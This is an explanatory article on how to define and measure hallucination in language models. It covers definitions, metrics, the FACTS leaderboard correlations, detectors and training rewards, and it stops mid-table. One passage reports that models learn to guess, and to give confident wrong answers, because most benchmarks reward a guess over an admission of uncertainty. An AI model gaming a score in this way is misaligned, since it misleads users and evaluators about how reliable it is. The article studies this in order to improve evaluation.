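# Building an evaluation suite for the different kinds of hallucination in language models

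## What is a hallucination, and how is one counted?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which their developers train on a very large body of writing. The text a model produces is fluent whether or not it is true. A model may cite a court case that does not exist, give a birthday that is a year off, or summarize a document using a figure the document does not contain. People usually call such a statement a hallucination.

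Computer scientists borrowed the term "hallucination" from psychology, where it means an unreal perception that feels real. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defends the borrowing on the grounds that hallucinated text reads as if it were based on real context, and a reader cannot easily tell that it isn't. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) mentions the philosophical objection that a model is indifferent to truth and so cannot misperceive anything.

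Early research dealt largely with systems that translated or summarised a given text. The standard definition in the 2022 survey, output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", fits that work. Researchers checked the output by comparing it with the source. A chatbot often has no source text. If someone asks when a bridge opened, the model answers from what it learned in training, and it is much less obvious what that answer should be faithful to.

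### The dispute over the word

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of hallucination. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, collected definitions from fourteen databases and found no consistent usage. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also reports an audit of 103 publications, with a survey of 171 practitioners, in which the definition varied between works. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus and that most papers measure one undifferentiated error rate. Some definitions require only that the text be fluent, while the strictest also require that the model assert the falsehood with unwarranted certainty.

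Nobody can say how often language models hallucinate without first defining what counts as a hallucination. *LAAF* (2026) sorts published studies of hallucination into five types but gives no overall frequency, because the studies use incompatible definitions, prompts and subject areas.

The main disagreement is over whether plain factual errors count as hallucinations. Two surveys from 2023 count them. Huang and colleagues divide hallucinations into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness, while Zhang and colleagues divide them into conflicts with the user's input, with the context and with established facts. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, illustrate a factuality failure with a model that names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, and a faithfulness failure with one that is asked to translate a sentence into Arabic and replies with a different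 English sentence.

In *HalluLens*, a benchmark paper from Meta, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object that both surveys conflate two problems. They use "factuality" for correctness about the world, and "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with what the model had access to, either in its training data or in the input. In their example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and answers that they took place in Tokyo in 2021. By late 2024 that answer is out of date, since Paris has hosted the Games, but it agrees with the training data, so Bang and colleagues count it as a factual error and not a hallucination. The answer "Cape Town" would be a hallucination, because the city has never hosted the Games and the answer does not fit the training data. A true statement can also be a hallucination under this definition. If a model is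 given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

Bang and colleagues call the Paris answer intrinsic because it is inconsistent with the input. They call the Cape Town answer extrinsic because it is inconsistent with the training data and nothing in the input could support or refute it. Both terms predate their paper, but "extrinsic" used to mean an addition that the source text neither supports nor contradicts, and such an addition may well be true.

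*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) puts the older scheme into symbols. Let R be the reference text and c a claim, meaning one checkable statement from the answer. If R implies that c is false (R ⊨ ¬c), the claim is an intrinsic hallucination. If R implies neither c nor its opposite (R ⊭ c and R ⊭ ¬c), the claim is extrinsic. Neither definition depends on whether c is true in the world. In an example from Alansari and Luqman, someone asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the reference contains only the author's name. The answer "Charles Dickens" contradicts the reference. Another answer names the correct author and adds that she "completed the manuscript in 1797", which is not in the reference but may be accurate. A grader who flags every claim the reference doesn't support will mark that addition as a hallucination, while a grader who flags only untrue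 claims may let it pass, so the two can report different rates for the same model on the same answers.

The narrow sense of hallucination used by Bang and colleagues has advantages. Errors with different causes need different fixes. A model can hallucinate less without learning any new facts if it declines to answer, or admits that it does not know, when it is unsure. Correcting an outdated fact requires new information, for example from documents that the system looks up before it answers. Bang and colleagues also argue that judging truth in the world requires an outside authority, which can be hard to define and sometimes controversial, while consistency is a relation between a model's output and the model's own data.

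The narrow sense has two drawbacks, though. It doesn't count a claim as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, so a model that repeats a falsehood from a web page in that data is not hallucinating. Outsiders can also rarely inspect the training data of a commercial model. *HalluLens* itself uses Wikipedia instead, assuming that most developers of advanced models train on it.

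The wide sense is more useful for an operator, the organisation that runs a product built on a language model and is responsible for its output. A customer who is told in 2026 that the latest Games took place in Tokyo has received a wrong answer, even if it matched the model's training data in 2023. The working definition of a hallucination is therefore a statement that a model presents as true but that is false or lacks support in the source it should rest on. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also counts both factual errors and unfaithfulness to the input as hallucinations.

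The objection is still right that a tester has to name the source before counting anything. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) adopts the distinction from *HalluLens* and makes naming the source the first step of any assessment. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tries to combine all the earlier definitions into one by defining a hallucination as inaccurate world modelling that becomes visible to the user. An evaluation using this definition has to state a reference world (what counts as true), a view (what part of it the model can observe) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). The Mars document shows why the policy matters, since "Paris" is the error if the document takes precedence and "Mars" is the error if the real world does. Neither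 verdict is wrong, but a tester has to choose one before grading the answer.

### Eight families

Sorting hallucinations by the source that should settle them gives eight families:

- Recall from memory covers short closed-book answers, which a model gives without documents or search and which a tester compares with a known reference answer.
- Questions about things that do not exist or cannot be known, such as an invented bookstore or an unsolved scientific problem, leave a model nothing to recall, so any specific answer is a fabrication.
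- Long answers from memory can contain dozens of factual claims, each of which needs its own check.
- Supplied documents are the yardstick for summaries and for answers about a contract, a manual or a patient's record, even where the document is mistaken.
- Web search and citations call for a look at the cited page, to see whether it exists and whether it supports the sentence that cites it.
- Reports of actions come from agents, which are models that operate software tools, and the log of actions shows whether an agent that claims to have run the tests or sent the email did so.
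- Code can call a function or import a package that nobody ever wrote, which the documentation or a trial run will expose.
- Images are the source for descriptions of them, and a model may describe a dog that the picture does not contain.

A kind of error should be its own family if it has a different source to check against, a different remedy, and scores that can move independently of the others. For example, errors of recall are checked against a reference answer, while errors about a supplied document are checked against that document. A model with poor recall needs more knowledge, a search tool or a greater readiness to abstain. More knowledge of the world will not help much if a model misreads a contract it has been given. Scores can also differ between kinds of error. *HalluWorld* (2026), a companion benchmark to the definition of Liu and colleagues, finds that the strongest models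 hardly ever misreport what they directly observe in a test environment, but still make errors of memory and errors about what will follow from an action.

Errors in dates and personal names, by contrast, belong to one family. Models may well do better on one than the other, but a tester checks both against the same sort of reference and would treat both with the same remedies. The weakest distinction in the list is probably between short and long answers from memory. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) leaves open whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones. Either way, the tester checks a different unit in each, and one remedy differs because a long answer can leave out its doubtful claims and still be useful.

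Some items in the published taxonomies fall outside the list. *LAAF* includes "ethical violation", the breach of a stated norm, which need not involve a false statement. Replying in English to a request for Arabic is a failure to follow instructions. Wrong arithmetic is harder to exclude, because a model that gives 50 as the value of 5 + 5 × 5 has presented something false as true. Huang and colleagues classify such errors as logical inconsistency. Mathematics tests already count them, and better reasoning is the way to fix them, so the suite can leave them to those tests.

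### From answers to counts

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the responses. SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues built at OpenAI, is a basic example. It has 4,326 short questions, each with a single reference answer. For the question of who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the reference answer is Michio Sugeno. The tester sends every question to the model and records the response. Grading thousands of responses by hand is slow, so a second language model, the judge, usually does it. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and returns a grade.

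Each response is then correct, wrong, or an abstention. An attempt is any response that is correct or wrong.

Benchmarks differ in how they grade hedged responses, which are harder to classify than most. One example from SimpleQA, by Wei and colleagues, asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. A response that correctly names Wout Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too, without being sure, counts as wrong, because contradicting the reference is wrong even with a hedge. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, includes an example in its instructions to the judge where a response disclaims knowledge of who devised a certain thought experiment and then offers two names, one of them right. The judge must record this as an abstention. *HalluScore* (2026) labels a cautious answer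 "no hallucination". It gives the same label to a correct answer with a false detail attached, although the annotators record the false detail. A model that hedges a lot will therefore look worse on SimpleQA than on the other two, even if it behaves the same way on all three.

After the judge has graded the responses to all N questions, the tester has counts of correct answers (c), wrong answers (w) and abstentions (a), where c + w + a = N. The metrics computed from these counts differ only in what they divide by what.

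Accuracy is c/N, the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. Wrong answers and abstentions lower it equally. The most literal error rate is w/N, wrong answers per question. The hallucination rate that Bang and colleagues report is w/(c + w), wrong answers per attempt, which excludes abstentions. Its complement, c/(c + w), is attempted accuracy.

Wei and colleagues combine accuracy and attempted accuracy into an F1 score, which is their harmonic mean: twice their product divided by their sum. It is low if either of them is low. In terms of the counts, F1 is 2c/(N + c + w). *Thomson* (2026) also applies it to SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, on the ground that it makes abstention "neither free nor fatal".

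*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) adds two more measures. The first, the hallucination rate, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, w/(N − c). It measures how often the model says something false, rather than admitting that it does not know, when it fails to produce the right answer. The second, the index, is the number of correct answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, 100(c − w)/N. It runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions score zero.

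Three invented models, each given the same 1,000 questions, show how much the choice matters. Model A gives 600 correct answers and 380 wrong ones, and abstains 20 times. Model B gives 450 correct and 150 wrong, and abstains 400 times. Model C gives 50 correct and 10 wrong, and abstains 940 times.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c/N | 60% | 45% | 5% |
| Attempted accuracy | c/(c + w) | 61.2% | 75% | 83.3% |
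| F1 of those two | 2c/(N + c + w) | 60.6% | 56.3% | 9.4% |
| Wrong answers per question | w/N | 38% | 15% | 1% |
| Wrong answers per attempt | w/(c + w) | 38.8% | 25% | 16.7% |
| Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate | w/(N − c) | 95% | 27.3% | 1.1% |
| Artificial Analysis's index | 100(c − w)/N | 22 | 30 | 4 |

A wins on accuracy and F1, B wins on the index, and C has the lowest figure on all three wrong-answer rates, so each could truthfully be advertised as the best on some measure. Yet C is nearly useless as a source of answers, since it attempts only 60 questions in 1,000. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a model which always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors at all. Such a model would score 0 on the index, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. That score would have placed fourth among the 36 models they tested. Real models also split in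 this way. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page in October 2026, three different models led on accuracy, the index and the hallucination rate.

Model A can score 95% on this measure with an accuracy of 60% because the measure covers only the 400 questions it failed to answer correctly. It gave a wrong answer to 380 of them. The Decoder's report on the benchmark said a high value indicates "overconfidence, not ignorance". The 95% is not the chance that a given answer is false, which for model A is 38.8%.

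Which of the three models is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Wei and colleagues suggest making that harm explicit by awarding 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −k for a wrong answer, then taking the average. The index is this average with k = 1. With the counts above, A scores highest of the three when k is below about 0.65, B when k is between about 0.65 and 2.9, and C when k is higher. Above k = 5, even C has a negative score, so the model that never answers beats all three. A service that gives drug doses should use a higher k than a trivia app, so the two may rightly choose different models.

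The penalty also determines when guessing raises a model's expected score. A model with probability q of being right gains an average of q points from answering and loses k(1 − q), so it should answer only if q exceeds k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% when k = 1 and 90% when k = 9, an example that Wei and colleagues use.

F1 rewards guessing at a lower level of confidence. Wei and colleagues warn that a model with a score below 50% always benefits from guessing when it is at least half sure. The threshold is actually lower than that. Under the formula 2c/(N + c + w), one more attempt raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds half of the current F1, which is about 28% for model B. Suppose B guesses on all 400 questions it had left open and gets 30% of them right. It now has 570 correct answers and 430 wrong ones. Its F1 rises from 56.3% to 57%, but its wrong answers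 nearly triple and its index drops from 30 to 14. Tuning a model to raise F1 can therefore make it less reliable.

AA-Omniscience has a fourth grade, for partly correct answers. One of its questions asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "28.0" is wrong, and "25" is partly correct because it is accurate but less detailed than required. With p such answers, N becomes c + p + w + a. The hallucination rate becomes w/(p + w + a) and the index stays at 100(c − w)/N, so partly correct answers count only in the denominators. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* keeps the same four grades for the current version of the benchmark but calls the index Net Score.

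A lenient judge can therefore improve a model's figures without marking any more answers correct. If the judge moves 50 of model B's 150 wrong answers into the partly correct class, accuracy stays at 45%, but the hallucination rate falls from 27.3% to 18.2% and the index rises from 30 to 35. The distinction between wrong and partly correct is also fine. Under the same judge instructions, "1.5" counts as wrong when the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a software package.

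Published reports sometimes get the denominator wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, defines the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It then reports 54 percent accuracy and an 88 percent hallucination rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These add up to 142 percent, so they cannot be shares of the same total. The figures fit if the denominator is the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly. That was 46 percent of all questions, and 88 percent of 46 percent is about 40 percent, the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly. Subtracting that share from the accuracy gives an index of 13 or 14, and the published index is 13.

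## Why is one benchmark not enough?

After settling on a definition and a formula, a tester still has to choose the questions. One good set would be enough if a model's score on one family of hallucination predicted its scores on the others. Published scores allow a rough check of this.

### Fifteen models on four tests

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues at Google, 2025) provides the most useful data. It covers fifteen models on four tests, which measure answers based on a supplied document, short answers from memory, answers found with a search engine, and answers to questions about images. Each score is the percentage of responses that count as accurate, and the overall score is the plain average of the four. Numbers in brackets are the models' ranks on each test.

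| Model | Average | Documents | Memory | Search | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 (4) | 76.4 (1) | 83.8 (1) | 46.1 (2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 (1) | 63.2 (2) | 63.9 (13) | 46.9 (1) |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 (3) | 55.8 (5) | 77.7 (2) | 44.1 (3) |
| Grok 4 | 53.6 | 54.7 (10) | 58.6 (3) | 75.3 (3) | 25.7 (14) |
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 (14) | 57.1 (4) | 74.8 (4) | 39.9 (8) |
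| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 62.1 (5) | 30.6 (10) | 73.2 (6) | 39.2 (9) |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.5 | 45.6 (12) | 51.5 (6) | 64.6 (12) | 40.1 (7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 | 69.9 (2) | 30.7 (9) | 60.0 (15) | 41.0 (6) |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.4 | 50.0 (11) | 43.2 (7) | 62.4 (14) | 41.8 (4) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49.1 | 61.8 (6) | 29.0 (11) | 74.5 (5) | 31.1 (12) |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 46.5 | 54.8 (9) | 33.2 (8) | 65.0 (11) | 33.1 (11) |
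| GPT-5 mini | 45.9 | 58.3 (7) | 16.0 (14) | 67.9 (7) | 41.5 (5) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 42.8 | 56.1 (8) | 20.4 (13) | 66.3 (9) | 28.6 (13) |
| o4-mini | 37.6 | 29.3 (15) | 20.5 (12) | 66.2 (10) | 34.5 (10) |
| Grok 4 Fast | 36.0 | 43.1 (13) | 15.8 (15) | 67.3 (8) | 17.7 (15) |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro has the highest average and beats its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 68.8 to 62.1. The whole of that lead comes from memory and search, where it is ahead by 13 and 20 points. On documents it is 5 points behind. Each of the two document scores has a margin of error of about 2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An operator that summarises contracts, and upgraded because of the average, would have switched to a model that did worse at the operator's own task. (The document test also fails responses that are too vague to be useful, so part of the drop may be unhelpfulness and not invention.)

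Further down the ranking, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet have almost the same average, 49.4 and 49.1. Sonnet is 12 points ahead on both documents and search, while GPT-5.1 is 14 points ahead on memory and 11 on images. All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier and most have newer successors, so the pattern matters more now than the ranking.

### How closely the rankings agree

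Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if the two orders have nothing to do with each other. To calculate it, take each model's rank on one test minus its rank on the other (d), square the differences, and add them up. With n models and no ties, the correlation is

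ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

OpenAI's o3, for example, ranks 14th on documents and 4th on memory, so d is 10 and d² is 100. The squared differences for all fifteen models sum to 402, and n(n² − 1) is 15 × 224 = 3,360. The correlation between documents and memory is 1 − (6 × 402)/3,360, or 0.28. The same calculation for the other pairs gives the third column below. The last column shows the results without the three Gemini models.

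| Pair of tests | Σd² | ρ, all 15 models | ρ, 12 models without Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and memory | 402 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| Documents and search | 538 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Memory and search | 430 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Documents and images | 260 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Memory and images | 258 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Search and images | 616 | −0.10 | −0.07 |

These figures are low for tests that are all supposed to measure factuality. Fifteen models make 105 pairs. In 62 of them (59%), the model that did better on documents also did better on memory. The same model did better on both documents and search in 57 pairs (54%), barely above the 50% expected by chance.

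Cheng and colleagues report two search scores for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 74.5 in their main table and 69.8 in the detailed search results. The scores may come from different settings, since the main table adds "Thinking" to the model's name. Using 69.8 instead of 74.5 leaves the correlation between documents and search at 0.04 and raises the one between memory and search only from 0.23 to 0.24.

### Reasons to doubt the correlations

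Fifteen models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. A standard approximation puts the 95% interval for the 0.28 correlation between documents and memory at roughly −0.3 to 0.7, which includes both no relation and a fairly strong one. That interval also assumes the models are independent, but they come from four companies and several are versions of one another. The individual correlations depend heavily on which models are included. As the last column of the table shows, removing the Gemini models raises the correlation between documents and search from 0.04 to 0.42 and lowers the one between documents and memory from 0.28 to about zero. However, none of the six correlations is high, with or without Gemini.

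The way Google chose the questions may also have lowered the correlations. Cheng and colleagues removed every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and for part of the set they also removed questions that a Gemini model got right with search. Removing questions that a model gets right lowers its score on that test but not on the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came 1st and 2nd on documents but 13th and 15th on search, and these two models account for 313 of the 538 in the sum of squared rank differences. So the correlation of 0.04 between documents and search probably understates how closely the two skills are related. Google filtered the memory test's questions with five open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) that are not in the table, which should have avoided this problem.

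Noise has a similar effect. The models ranked 7th to 14th on search are within 5.5 points of each other, and each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so rerunning the benchmark with new questions would change their order.

A weak correlation between two tests is also hard to interpret, because the tests may measure different things or one of them may be bad. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which makes this point in a comparison of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, found weak correlations even among safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies a check from measurement theory to language models. Tests of the same thing should correlate with each other, and more strongly than tests of different things do. The FACTS scores don't allow this check because they include only one test for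 each family.

HalluLens, Meta's benchmark, can partly supply it. Bang and colleagues gave thirteen older models three tests, which covered short answers from memory, long answers from memory, and questions about things that don't exist. The last test came in two versions, one with scrambled names of species and medicines and one with made-up businesses, events and products. The formula above, applied to their published scores, gives 0.73 between the two versions. It gives 0.48 to 0.62 between the three different tests, using errors per attempt for the short answers and the share of supported claims for the long ones. Bang and colleagues also report that their short-answer test ranks models much as SimpleQA does. So tests of the same family agree better than tests of different families, but not by a wide margin.

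These correlations are higher than most of those from FACTS, perhaps because all three HalluLens tests depend on a model's memory of facts, or on its ability to detect when it has none. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) compared fourteen models and also found that those that wrote more accurate descriptions in Chinese were better at locating false passages in a Chinese text, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The paper attributes this to both tasks relying on the model's memory of facts. If so, scores correlate when the hallucinations being tested share a source, which supports sorting hallucinations by source.

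Even with a correlation of 0.6, a model can rank high on one benchmark and low on another. GPT-4o ranked first of the thirteen models on long answers and third on short ones, but tenth on invented names, where it accepted the false premise 42% of the time.

The remaining objection is that one average is easy to compare and to explain to a manager. Cheng and colleagues publish an average for comparison, but say that the separate scores give the fullest picture. The average is a fairly good guide at the top of the table, where Gemini 3 Pro is in the top four on every test and GPT-5 is in the top five. An operator that can afford either model and has no special task could reasonably choose by the average. It is a poor guide in the middle of the table, where models with nearly equal averages, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, have very different strengths.

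### What accuracy hides

A single figure can mislead even within one family. On the FACTS memory test, o3 answered 57.0% of the questions correctly and abstained on 1.9%, while GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% correctly and abstained on 67.6%. The remaining answers, about 41% for o3 and about 16% for GPT-5 mini, were wrong, except perhaps for a few that the judge could not grade. Accuracy alone shows that o3 gave three and a half times as many correct answers, but not that it also gave two and a half times as many wrong ones.

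That does not make GPT-5 mini the better model. When it did answer, it was right 49.6% of the time, against 58.2% for o3. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, GPT-5 mini scores just below zero and o3 scores about 16 points per 100 questions. GPT-5 mini moves ahead when the penalty reaches about 1.7 points per error, but both models then score well below zero, so an operator who weighs errors that heavily should not use either for questions this hard.

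GPT-5 and o3 make a cleaner comparison, which Cheng and colleagues also point out. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of questions correctly, abstained on 13.3% and got the other 31% wrong. Per 100 questions, it gave 1.3 fewer correct answers than o3 and 10 fewer wrong ones. A ranking by accuracy puts o3 first, even though most operators would gladly accept that trade.

In the detailed FACTS results, the rank correlation between models' memory and search results is 0.79 for abstention rate, compared with 0.23 for accuracy. How readily a model abstains seems fairly stable, at least across these two tests, unlike its accuracy, so a single test might be enough to measure abstention.

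The same habit of declining to answer explains an odd result in the HalluLens scores. The correlation between models' scores on short questions and on invented names is 0.62 when the short questions are scored by errors per attempt, but only 0.05 when they are scored by accuracy. Much of the difference comes from Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B, which declined to answer 83% of the short questions. It therefore had the lowest accuracy of the thirteen models, and anyone choosing a model by that score would have rejected it first, even though it was second best on the invented-names test.

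### Why guessing pays

Accuracy also affects how models behave, because developers try to raise it. Suppose a benchmark awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a chance p of being right scores p points on average by answering, so answering scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

GPT-5 could have matched o3's accuracy by guessing on the 13.3% of questions it left unanswered. If one in ten of those guesses had been right, its accuracy would have risen from 55.7% to 57.0%, and its error rate from 31% to 43%.

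*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that hallucinations persist largely because developers optimise models to do well on tests, and most tests reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty, so the models learn to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and HLE, which are among the most widely cited benchmarks, give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

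With a penalty of k points per wrong answer, as in the previous section, answering raises the expected score only if p exceeds k/(1 + k). A tester who wants a model to abstain whenever its confidence is below t can set k/(1 + k) equal to t. This gives a penalty of t/(1 − t), which is 3 points for a threshold of 75%.

An experiment with two small models suggests that language models respond to such incentives. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained the models with a reward of 1 for a correct short answer, 0.1 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. A guess therefore has a higher expected reward than declining only if its chance of being right is above 10%. One of the models, Qwen3-4B, answered 70.6% of SimpleQA's questions wrongly before the training and 13.0% afterwards. Its correct answers fell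 from 2.7% to 1.8%, so it made fewer errors by declining more often, not by learning new facts. The training had other components too, so the reward for declining may not account for the whole change.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends changing the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate the leaderboards, and says that additional hallucination tests won't solve the problem. This is plausible advice for changing what developers train for, since one more specialised test won't outweigh a dozen famous ones that reward guessing. An operator choosing between finished models still needs a suite, though, because better scoring would show which models guess but not whether a model with an excellent memory misreads documents.

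### How a benchmark goes stale

A benchmark can stop being informative once its questions are in the training data, because a model can then score well by having seen the answers. The score alone doesn't show that this has happened. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) asks questions that many people would answer with a popular misconception, and it became a standard test of truthfulness and hallucination. Bang and colleagues concluded in 2025 that it was saturated, because its questions were in the training data of newer models.

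They also found faults in TruthfulQA itself. One reference answer is that there is no strong scientific evidence that kindergarten is crucial to children's development, a claim that published studies dispute. Another is that recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country, but Thailand decriminalised cannabis for a time after the benchmark came out, and the question did not mention recreational use. Some items also accept "I have no comment" as a correct answer.

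The most common way of scoring TruthfulQA is another source of error. The tester gives the model several answers to choose from, instead of letting it write its own, and counts the one it assigns the highest probability. An option may get the highest probability because its tone resembles the model's own. Bang and colleagues examined Llama-3.1-405B's errors under this method and found more than 200 items, about a quarter of the test, where the model's answer could have been factually correct. If so, the score understated the model's truthfulness, while leaked questions would have inflated the score. The score alone doesn't show how far these two errors cancel out.

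A second test of the same family can help detect leaked answers. If a model's score jumps on an old public test but not on one with new questions, leakage is a likely cause.

### Detectors and training methods

Most of the evidence suggests that detectors for one family of hallucination do not also work on the others. If hallucinations were all one thing, a method for detecting or preventing one family should work on the rest.

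Many detectors estimate how uncertain a model is and treat uncertain answers as suspect. A common measure of their quality, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that guesses at random.

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, tested several hallucination detectors on six small open models. One of them, semantic entropy, asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. It was the best at detecting errors when models answered from memory, since a model that lacks a fact tends to invent a different one each time. It did poorly when the answer had to come from a supplied text. In a test where the supplied passages contradicted themselves, its AUROC for one model was 0.47, slightly worse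 than chance, while a detector that tracks how much attention the model pays to the supplied text reached 0.72. Hajji and colleagues suggest that a contradictory passage leads a model to make the same mistake every time, which semantic entropy can't detect.

In a broader comparison, Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty measures on four tasks, a test of faithfulness to a supplied text and the three HalluLens tests. They ranked the measures on each task and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, another rank correlation. Average agreement between tasks for the same model was only 0.09 to 0.13, compared with 0.30 to 0.71 between models on the same task. The best detector for one family is therefore close to a random pick for another. The study covers only three small models, all several generations old, because it relied on responses that people had already checked by hand. Larger models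 may behave differently.

A good result on one benchmark may not even show that a detector works for that family. *PARALLAX* (2026) compares detectors that use a model's internal states with a simple baseline that uses only the text. On some benchmarks, the baseline can tell true answers from false ones because they are worded differently. A detector that does no better than the baseline there is probably relying on the same differences in wording. On benchmarks where the models generate new answers, the baseline does no better than chance.

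The evidence on training gives more support to the idea of a common remedy. Wang and colleagues' method improved results on both memory and documents. On the public part of the FACTS document test, the share of responses with no unsupported claims rose from 35% to 79% for one model and from 47% to 79% for the other. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, wrong answers fell from 61.5% to 27.9% and from 65.9% to 28.9%. But the training data included examples of both kinds of hallucination, so these results do not show that a remedy for one also reduces the other.

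Part of the improvement came from the models saying less. On the document test, the number of claims per response fell from 14.2 to 5.4 for the first model and from 8.5 to 4.2 for the second. On FactScore, which tests long answers from memory, the trained models refused 20% and 30% of questions, and each refusal counted as fully accurate. An operator may want shorter, more cautious answers, but the accuracy score does not distinguish these from answers that are as detailed as before and more reliable.

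Wang and colleagues also tried a variant in which the judge checked every step of the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. This improved results on documents but worsened them on LongFact, another test of long answers from memory. They think the decline probably happened because the judge counted tentative steps as false claims, although the model went on to correct them. A developer who had run only the document test would have adopted the variant.

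## How do you measure what a model says from memory?

Three of the eight families concern answers from memory: short recall, questions about things that don't exist or can't be known, and long answers. Each needs its own tests, all of them closed-book, meaning the model can't look anything up.

### Short answers

SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 questions, is a typical test of short recall. Wei and colleagues asked the question writers for questions with a single undisputed answer that doesn't change over time. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and a question stayed in the set only if the two answers agreed. Each question also had to draw at least one wrong answer from the OpenAI models of the time. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the reference answers are still faulty.

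SimpleQA Verified is a set of 1,000 questions that researchers at Google made from SimpleQA in 2025 by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and resolving cases where sources disagreed about the answer. It is cleaner and cheaper to run than the original, but its scores are less precise. For a model that gets half the questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points with 1,000 questions and 1.5 points with the original 4,326.

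FACTS Parametric, the memory test in Google's FACTS suite, has 2,104 questions. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open-weight models all got wrong, and three people checked them.

SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric are therefore hard sets, and error rates on them don't describe ordinary use. Suppose the 2,104 questions had come from a pool of 20,000 ordinary ones. A new model that misses half of them but answers everything else in the pool correctly has an error rate of 50% on the test and about 5% on the whole pool. A hard set is still good for comparing models, because questions that every model answers correctly don't help rank them.

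Jackson and colleagues designed AA-Omniscience around economically relevant subjects. The first version had 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, on 42 topics in six domains: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. For this version, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had already published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones.

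Scores from the two versions are not comparable, so a change from one to the other doesn't show whether a model improved. Most models score lower on version 1.1 because the easy questions were removed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher: its Net Score (correct answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions) rose from 43 to 46.

Artificial Analysis publishes some of the new questions and keeps the rest private. It reports that, across 86 models at launch, scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. An operator can therefore run the public questions on its own set-up and, for now, expect a score close to the full test's. If a gap opened later, it would suggest that questions had leaked.

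### Reading the current results

These were the leaders on the three measures of version 1.1 at the start of November 2026, before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. The figures marked "about" or "under" are calculated from the published ones using the formulas in the first section, and the others come from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Net Score | Correct | Wrong, per question | Hallucination rate |
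|---|---|---|---|---|
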